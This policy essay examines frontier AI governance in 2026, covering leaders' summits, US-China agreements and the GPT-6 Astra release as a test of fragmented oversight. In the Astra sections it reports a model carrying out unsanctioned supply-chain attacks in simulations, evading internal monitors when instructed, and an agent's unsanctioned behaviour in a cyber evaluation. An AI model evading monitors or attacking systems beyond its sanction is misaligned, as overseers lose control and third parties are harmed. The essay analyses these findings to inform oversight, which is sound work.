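The FSB's next publication, completed in October, returned to firms that use AI. It set out practices for adopting AI responsibly and was one of several reports for the American G20 presidency. Hodge (2026), in *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, describes them as practices that financial institutions should consider, so they are voluntary. The Trump administration was evidently willing to work on AI through a global body when the work was limited to finance and not binding. Bailey told ministers that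 safe adoption across the financial system would remain on the FSB's agenda in 2027. By early December, the FSB had published no comparable guidance on releasing frontier models.

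## What is lost when heads of government leave the subject to technical bodies

G20 leaders left bank regulation to officials but kept asking for reports on it. No comparable meeting of leaders asks the AI institutes for their results. How much that matters depends on what a president or prime minister can do that a capable official cannot.

### What leaders can do

Leaders can set deadlines that other people take seriously. Velasco and colleagues count the AI summits' regular schedule among their strengths, because each meeting gave governments and companies a date to prepare for. The best example is the safety frameworks. Most of the companies that signed the Seoul Commitments went on to publish one, and only three had done so before Seoul. The Paris deadline may have prompted most of the other frameworks, although the EU was drafting its own requirement at the same time.

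A deadline also needs someone to collect the work, and nobody in Paris collected the thresholds that ministers had planned.

Leaders can also get promises from companies. A chief executive who would send a lobbyist to meet an official will usually come in person to meet a prime minister. The officials who prepare a leader's summit, known as sherpas, can use its visibility to press for commitments beforehand. Velasco and colleagues think leaders also gave companies' safety teams a boost. They offer no example, but two of their contributors worked at Google DeepMind and they had consulted organisers of the earlier summits, so they were in a good position to know, though they also had some interest in thinking the summits worked.

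Promises made to a head of government can lose force when that leader leaves office. Rishi Sunak got three companies to promise early access to their models, but he was out of office eight months after the Bletchley summit.

The third power, settling conflicts between ministries, gets less attention. The political scientist Robert Putnam described how it works in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), using the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Each policy had supporters inside its own government, but they had been losing the argument. The summit helped them win because each leader could point to what the other was giving in return. An energy department could not have made that trade because it had no authority to bargain over German growth.

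Frontier AI divides governments in a similar way. A trade ministry wants exports, an intelligence agency wants secrecy, and a science ministry may want to publish test results. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, played down his differences with the commerce secretary over selling AI chips to China, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A president can settle such a dispute quickly, but may side with the ministry that cares least about safety.

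### A fixed place on the agenda

Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues looked for a way to keep leaders involved even when the host had other interests. They preferred two separate tracks, one for the governance of advanced AI and the other for its use in the public interest. They also considered limiting the summits to advanced AI, adding its benefits, or covering many other subjects as France planned, but they worried that the French approach would entangle frontier AI in wider disputes, such as those over social media.

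Countries would qualify for the first track through their AI capabilities, experts, regulations or authority over leading developers. AI companies could attend as observers. The past, present and next hosts would plan together, and a committee of the core countries would maintain a multi-year agenda. A small permanent staff would track promises. Between summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress and prepare decisions for the leaders.

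This could have helped with the thresholds. France, as the next host, would have been involved in planning the Seoul summit. An interim meeting in late 2024 would have shown how little work governments had done, and the permanent staff could have put the subject on the Paris agenda.

The plan's weakness is that each host would keep final authority over what its summit produced, so France or India could have held the meetings on advanced AI and still left the results out of its declaration. Velasco and colleagues saw that stricter rules might make leaders less interested in hosting, since leaders invest effort in a summit partly because they can shape it. They concluded that political will matters more than any particular design. Their plan would therefore help a distracted or inexperienced host, but not one that wanted the summit to be about something else.

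### What officials do better

Technical bodies survive elections better than summits do. Britain's AI institute has worked under three prime ministers, and its American counterpart under presidents from both parties. Both changed their names and priorities but kept testing models. The summits dropped their original subject, safety, in only fifteen months, between Bletchley and Paris.

Officials and scientists also have time for details that leaders will never look at, such as the mismatched scores in the Network's first joint test. A communiqué could not have fixed those scores, but an international threshold would be useless without agreement on such details.

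Officials in technical bodies also have less reason to perform for the public. Vice-President Vance's speech became one of the main news stories of the Paris summit, but the American institute kept working with its foreign counterparts. Officials who meet in private can change their minds or admit that a test failed without embarrassing their governments.

Economists make a related argument for independent central banks. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break that promise before an election, so the promise may be more credible if someone else sets interest rates. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, but found no measurable effect on growth.

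AI creates a similar temptation, since a government that has just attracted a large investment from an AI company may be reluctant to announce that the company's new model is dangerous. But Alesina and Summers found only a correlation between central bank independence and low inflation, and countries that dislike inflation may also be more likely to create independent central banks. The comparison is also limited because a central bank has a numerical target and a tool for reaching it, while most AI institutes have neither.

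The institutes are also not very independent. Ministers rewrote the remits of the British and American institutes within a four-month period in 2025. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt British testing. Technical work continues after leaders lose interest in it, but it may not survive if they oppose it.

### Who answers for the result

Leaving a subject to officials can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. *Depoliticisation* (2006), by the political scientists Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, describes three ways politicians distance themselves from a decision. Ministers can give the decision to another body, as Britain did in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. They can commit to a fixed rule, such as an exchange-rate target. Or they can persuade voters that outside forces, such as globalisation, leave the government no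 choice.

Flinders and Buller find the word "depoliticisation" misleading, because a decision remains political after it moves to a technical body. It still helps some people at the expense of others, but voters have more trouble seeing who made it.

AI governance has examples of each method. Governments have delegated testing to institutes. The EU uses a fixed threshold of computing power to decide which developers have extra duties. Politicians and executives often argue that competition with China rules out slowing down, presenting a choice as a necessity.

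The British government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates along with the task of controlling inflation. The Bank's governor must write a public letter to the chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point away from the target. Most AI institutes have a task but no such power. If a model that Britain had tested later caused a disaster, a minister could refer reporters to the institute. Its director could reply that the institute only gives advice, and the company's chief executive could add that British officials had seen the model first.

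The loss of accountability is easy to exaggerate. The summits did little for it either, since no leader suffered politically for the missing thresholds. The Network's guide to testing is also public and specific enough to dispute, unlike a vague declaration. Accountability suffers most when officials make a consequential decision in private, as with the classified American threshold for cyberattack capabilities. An elected leader who defended that decision in public would provide accountability that technical skill cannot.

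### Leaders came back in 2026

By the end of 2026, it was no longer reasonable to conclude that heads of government had lost interest in frontier AI risk, though it had been in February, after the New Delhi summit.

G7 leaders met AI executives at Evian in June and issued a statement on advanced AI. The American export controls had just taken Anthropic's best models offline, so the leaders had recently seen how one government could cut off the others' access. But the G7 excludes China. The United States also takes over its presidency in 2027, and a reluctant host can drop a subject from the G7 agenda as easily as from an AI summit's.

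In September, European and other leaders called for mandatory testing. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on 23 September. President Xi Jinping was in Washington that week for a state visit and discussed AI, among other subjects, with President Trump.

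Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, in Beijing, Washington, Shenzhen and Miami. Bessent said the two countries' leaders had never met so often in a single year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). These meetings involved the leaders of the two main AI powers and left only a short gap before the next deadline, which was no longer true of the AI summits.

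### The September agreement

At the Washington summit, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents.

The official texts are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Trump proposed the term because he dislikes the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, not only about machines that far outperform people. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text still refers to AI.

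| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Bessent says the presidents agreed on it for military decisions | Xi calls for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of the military |
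| Further rules, November | Trump warns that regulation could harm innovation | Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks |

China and the United States have held at least one session of the dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman who said the first session was part of the two countries' regular trade talks, shortly before the summit. The two governments had held talks on AI before this arrangement. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not meet again before Biden left office.

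That history shows the risk of agreements that depend on two leaders. The new dialogue has a better chance of lasting in one respect, because it is part of a series of trade talks that both countries have strong reasons to continue. But if those talks collapse, the dialogue could end too.

A second round was due in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. No public report of a separate November round had appeared by early December.

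#### A hotline without a list of emergencies

Bessent described the incident channel as a way for each country to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. This would be hard for a government, because it would have to admit to its main rival that one of its leading companies had failed. The channel would also fill a gap, since China is outside the Network.

Neither the United States nor China has explained what counts as a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have to tell China about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

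Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Operators sent test messages every hour to check that the line worked. In 1971, the two governments agreed on a list of events that called for a warning, such as an accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Eight years would be a long time to wait for a similar list for AI. Technical bodies could help write one now, since the EU code already sorts AI incidents by the harm they cause.

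A channel also fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit addressed part of that problem separately. ABC News reported that the two governments had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

### What happened in Shenzhen

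Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the trip's major achievements.

AsiaOne quotes him saying first that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Unlike the first version, the second would not cover a drone choosing a target, because a drone strike can be a small part of an operation that a general has already approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

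The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention it. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington. This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it describes what Xi wants rather than what the two presidents agreed.

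At an earlier meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more weapons, but so far its only source is one minister's television interview.

The claim that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety has even less support. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which does not specify the guardrails, and it does not appear in the Chinese account. The claim also fits poorly with Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), which describes contrasting approaches at the same meeting. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.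 A president could accept a few bilateral limits while opposing global rules, but nobody has published such limits.

The competition also continued. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University had told ABC News in September that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that the value they placed on AI in their rivalry made "aggressive action together" very difficult, and her judgement still looked right after Shenzhen.

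#### How an earlier deal was more exact

Leaders of rival powers can do better than this. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal companies' trade secrets through hacking to give its own firms an advantage. They put ministers in charge of the follow-up, scheduled two meetings a year and created a hotline for urgent cases.

The agreement had mixed results. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but that the decline had started in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The promise was clear enough for them to make that accusation, while the public statements on AI from 2026 are too vague for either government to accuse the other of violating them.

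### Who prepared the meetings

The available evidence suggests that technical bodies did not supply the material for these agreements, which makes moving the detailed work to them look less successful.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, a few days before the presidents met. He kept chip export controls out of the discussion, which probably made an agreement easier. Berkowitz also says Bessent played the main role in promoting the channel, and Global Times describes talks run through the trade system. None of these accounts mentions the American AI institute, its Chinese counterpart or the UN Panel.

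Trade negotiators meet often, know one another and have direct access to their presidents, but they are not well placed to judge whether a particular failure in a model is serious or whether two tests measure the same thing. The institutes would have an obvious role in the plan to exchange testing practice, and American officials could start with the Network's published guide.

The FSB may have had a small indirect influence. In August, three weeks before the alert proposal, Andrew Bailey warned a group of finance ministers about frontier AI, and Bessent belongs to that group as treasury secretary. The timing suggests a link, but Bessent had plenty of other reasons to act after the summer's incidents.

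The companies had the easiest access. Besides their briefing at the Security Council, the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended the state dinner for Xi, ABC News reported. That week OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Executives know things about frontier models that officials do not, but they also have products to protect. A leader who hears mainly from them therefore lacks the independent evidence that AI institutes exist to provide.

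ABC News reported that Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the September agreements as an effort to make the presidents' personal diplomacy last longer. He pointed to the agreements' emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management. Leaders and technical bodies could help each other here, because the presidents have opened a channel that no institute could have created, and specialists now need to write the procedures for using it.

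### From Miami to Geneva

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to their tariff truce, so trade may take up much of their time. An announcement about who will staff the incident channel, or a short list of events that would trigger a warning, would be a modest but useful result for AI.

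Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It meets one of the conditions Velasco and colleagues set for a host, which is to be a neutral place where both the United States and China would be willing to go. A month earlier, governments are due to negotiate common understandings on AI at the UN's Global Dialogue in New York, so leaders in Geneva could take up whatever diplomats fail to settle.

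The Swiss organisers could revive the best feature of the early summits without a new institution or a long declaration. They could ask each company that signed in Seoul to report publicly on its framework, and each government that endorsed the ministers' statement to explain where it now thinks the thresholds should be. By the time of the Swiss summit, three years will have passed since both groups made those promises.

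## Do the separate forums add up to a working system?

The Geneva summit will join many other forums for governing AI, and nobody coordinates them all. Companies write safety frameworks, EU officials enforce a code, government institutes test models, a UN panel reviews the science, and American and Chinese officials are setting up an incident channel. Scholars asked whether AI needs a central institution well before most of these forums existed, and OpenAI's 2026 release of its Astra models is a good case for testing their answers.

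### One central body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international agreements to compare centralised governance with separate forums. They found good arguments for both.

A central body can carry more political weight. The WTO's rules, for example, made negotiators of environmental treaties wary of restricting trade. Taking part in one body also takes fewer resources than taking part in many, which matters most to small and poor countries. Small states, unlike large ones, have to choose which meetings to send experts to. In July 2026 the UN's Global Dialogue met in Geneva, governments signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, and the Network met in Seoul. Kenya, the only country in both WAICO and the Network, had a stake in all three.

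But central bodies tend to be slow. The first round of GATT trade talks took 8 months in 1947, and the round that began in 1986, with far more countries, took 91 months. If a powerful member captures or abandons a central body, no other forum may be ready to take over. A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because a rule that every major power will accept is often weak.

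Forum shopping could be evidence for or against a fragmented system. A company or government can choose the least demanding forum, or simply the most convenient one. Anthropic did something like this in September 2026, when it gave Mythos 5.1 to American bodies before release but not to the British institute. But developing countries used the same freedom to challenge the WTO's patent rules, which would have been harder with a single forum.

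Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for now, and recommended watching whether the separate institutions were "self-organising or simply inadequate".

Their argument about speed only partly fits frontier AI. The fastest decision of 2026, the American order against Anthropic's models, came from one government acting alone. The international forums have not agreed on thresholds in the more than two years since Seoul, so having many forums does not guarantee speed.

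### GPT-6 Astra, from first warning to release

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating, the highest in its framework, for its upcoming model Astra. It announced this publicly the next day and promised tests with government agencies and some AI safety organisations, but did not name them.

OpenAI had few duties to warn anyone directly, and no American federal law required it to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The EU's AI Office was entitled to a report on the model by the day of release, with a short extension in some cases. Britain's institute relied on an agreement with the company.

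The people with the clearest power to demand changes worked at OpenAI. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while staff strengthened the model's protections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September, attributes the final decision to the company's leaders. Outsiders can read only a summary of the safeguards report that informed the decision. The full version contains details that could help attackers.

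Outside OpenAI, the American government had the most influence. Its tests are officially voluntary, but OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic in June. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that the company had gone through its standard testing process with the government, which asked for no changes. The public doesn't know whether Astra met the government's own threshold, which is classified.

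The same government had been much stricter with a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. In June OpenAI limited the model to about 20 partners approved by Washington (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026), which cites The Information. The Commerce Department cleared a wide release in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*).

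No published rule explains why GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval for each customer when Astra, the stronger model, apparently did not. There are reasonable explanations, though. Astra refused 91.5% of the hostile cyber requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Officials also had two more months to prepare for Astra.

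The British institute, AISI, had tested Astra before its release. On 28 September, AISI published an evaluation in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both could be right, since they come from different tests, but a regulator would want to know why they differ. AISI could publish its result but had no power to require an explanation or a fix.

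The EU had that power. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A working link between a company's disclosure and a regulator might look like this, although the question came about two months after Astra went on sale.

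### What the British test added in December

On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built, without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with the newer one succeeding 12 times out of 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

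The models had their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore doesn't prove that an ordinary customer could use the public version to break into a real company. AISI does think it supports the Critical rating that OpenAI gave both models, so a government body has now backed a company's rating of its own models.

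But the safeguards needed checking more than the rating did. OpenAI had already accepted that the models were dangerous without safeguards, and it released them because it judged the safeguards sufficient. A test with the safeguards off cannot show whether that judgement was right. Four private organisations had tried to get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before its release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This is useful evidence, but OpenAI selected the testers, set the criteria and reported the result.

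The timing also limited what the test could change. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model within days, and the public saw the result about two weeks after the launch. GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for almost three months. AISI had needed five months to build the network, so it may not have been able to test GPT-6 Astra on it much earlier.

Agencies within Britain coordinated well. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the network's design, and on the day of the announcement it published its own response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations. Foreign hospitals and banks could read the advice online, but no international forum had a duty to send it to them.

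| Who | Entitled to hear before release? | Able to demand a change? | Able to stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders and board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American government | No, but it tested by agreement | In practice, through pressure | Probably, with export controls |
| EU's AI Office | A report by release day, with a possible extension | Yes, once the model is on sale in the EU | It can restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |
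| California | Regular risk summaries | Only by enforcing state law | No |
| British institute | No, but it tested by agreement | No | No |
| Other Network members | No | No shared power | No shared power |
| China | No | No | No |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No |

No published arrangement gave early notice of Astra's rating to any of the more than 160 UN members outside the EU, other than Britain and the United States. Most of their officials therefore probably learned of it from OpenAI's website or the press. A few may have heard privately, since Britain and the United States share intelligence with Australia, Canada and New Zealand in the Five Eyes alliance. The alliance warned in June that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months.

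A government can try to block a model at home, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023 on privacy grounds. But a block offers little protection from cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the model in a country where it is still available.

### The links that exist

The forums are better connected than a list of their names suggests, though most of the connections did little in the Astra case.

| Link | What it connects | Weakness in the Astra case |
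|---|---|---|
| Shared experts | The Safety Report, the UN Panel, the EU code and the scientists' dialogues | The experts can warn but have no say over a release |
| G7 and OECD reporting | Developers with readers in any country | Reports are yearly and cover company practice, not one model |
| Agreed test methods | The ten members of the Network | The first guide does not cover agents |
| The EU code's reference to the Network | Companies that signed the code with government testers | The Network has no duty to issue warnings |
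| Overlapping members | The Network, the G7, the UN bodies and WAICO | A government in two forums may still keep what it knows to itself |

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened the framework for reporting on it. Developers answer a common questionnaire on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, and developers are supposed to update them every year. Twenty organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had taken part by the time the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025).

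Each company organises its safety framework differently, so common questions make companies easier to compare. A government with no testing institute can read the answers for free. But the OECD does not verify that companies do what they describe. The system is also far too slow to warn anyone about a particular model, since OpenAI released Astra 28 days after its first conclusion about the rating. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

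Test methods are a more promising link, but the Network's agreements don't yet cover the December result. Astra acted as an agent in that test, using software tools over many steps, and the members have only planned guidance on agents. If the French or Japanese institute got a different result on its own test network, it would be hard to tell whether the models or the tests differed. AISI could help by letting trusted members repeat its test, but each extra copy of a realistic attack exercise is a security risk.

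The institutions show some signs of organising themselves, as Cihon and colleagues thought they might. The Safety Report narrowed its scope to make room for the UN Panel. The EU code gave companies a reason to consider the Network's warnings. AISI also expects to test models from other developers, which would let governments compare them with Astra on the same scale. All of this is voluntary, and nobody can stop a participant from reversing it.

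### The gaps

#### No common threshold

At least three definitions of a dangerous cyber capability could apply to Astra. OpenAI has its Critical level, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified score, and the EU code lets each company define its own measurable risk levels. Officials in two countries could disagree about whether the same model's cyber capabilities are dangerous.

The Astra tests show how easily this could happen. OpenAI's experts watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and turn one into a working attack. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in its main test, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating. Another developer with only Irregular's results might have defended a lower rating, and no common rule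 would have shown that rating to be wrong.

#### No shared incident reporting

In 2026, AISI discovered unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber evaluation that covered seven models and 122 runs. It published an account of the incident with a technical report, and promised to share more as it investigated. This was good practice, but no Network rule required it.

Developers, by contrast, face several overlapping sets of rules. The same break-in might require separate reports to the EU and California, with different deadlines, and New York will soon add a third. None of these rules requires developers to warn the country where the damaged computers are. In 2025 the OECD published a common 29-item format for AI incident reports, but using it is optional.

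#### No forum with both China and a power to act

China belongs to the forums that discuss frontier risk but not to those that can restrict a model. The incident channel with the United States comes closest to filling this gap, but it would only let the two governments warn each other and would not require either to act.

The two sides see similar dangers, but no forum has the job of turning their separate warnings into a common response. China's top intelligence official has warned about American AI models, much as the Five Eyes and the chair of the Financial Stability Board have warned about frontier AI in general, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If a Chinese developer released a model as capable as Astra, American and European officials would be in the position that Chinese officials were in this time, and they would have less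 recourse if anyone could download the model.

### What overlap protects and what it doesn't

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that several forums are safer than one because work continues when a government withdraws. There is considerable evidence for this. The United States took no part in the Network's third joint test, but the other members finished it. It did not back the latest Safety Report and voted against the UN Panel, but both expert groups published on time. If a single body had been responsible for all this work, American opposition might have stopped it.

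The overlap was much less useful in September 2026, when the White House interrupted the British institute's early access to new models. Several groups of scientists can write a report, and several governments can improve a test method, but only a developer can provide its unreleased model, so no other forum could replace the lost access. Most of the leading developers are American, which lets the US government interrupt early testing in other countries. The EU's legal powers are a partial backup, though they may not cover a model that is still in development or that its developer never sells in Europe.

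Some of the forums that appear to back each other up also depend on the same people. Staff from Britain's AI institute help run the Safety Report's secretariat, Britain coordinates the Network, and the institute publishes some of the most informative tests of new models. If a future British government cut the institute's budget, all three would suffer. Yoshua Bengio's departure would also weaken several forums.

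So separate forums preserve shared knowledge fairly well and are rather bad at preserving the power to act, but a central authority isn't necessarily the answer. To stop Astra, such a body would have needed early access to the model, enough staff to judge it within four weeks, and legal power over an American company. The US government has rejected global governance of AI, and a treaty weak enough for both the US and China to sign would probably provide none of these. Negotiations could also take years, during which governments might put off improving the existing forums.

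A narrower kind of centralisation looks more achievable. In April 1986 the Soviet government kept quiet about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. By September governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force a month later. It requires a country that has an accident likely to spread radiation across its borders to notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all signed. The convention gives nobody the power to close a reactor, which is partly why rivals could agree to it so quickly, but they did so only after a disaster.

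Governments could write a similar rule for AI, covering serious incidents and any model given its developer's highest danger rating. The existing forums would continue their separate work, and a small office would pass warnings on to every member, with advice for defenders. Companies might respond by avoiding the highest rating, so the rule would work better if outside testers could also trigger a warning. The rule would not have delayed Astra's release, but a government without an AI institute or powerful allies would have received an official warning in August, with nearly four weeks to prepare before the model went on sale.
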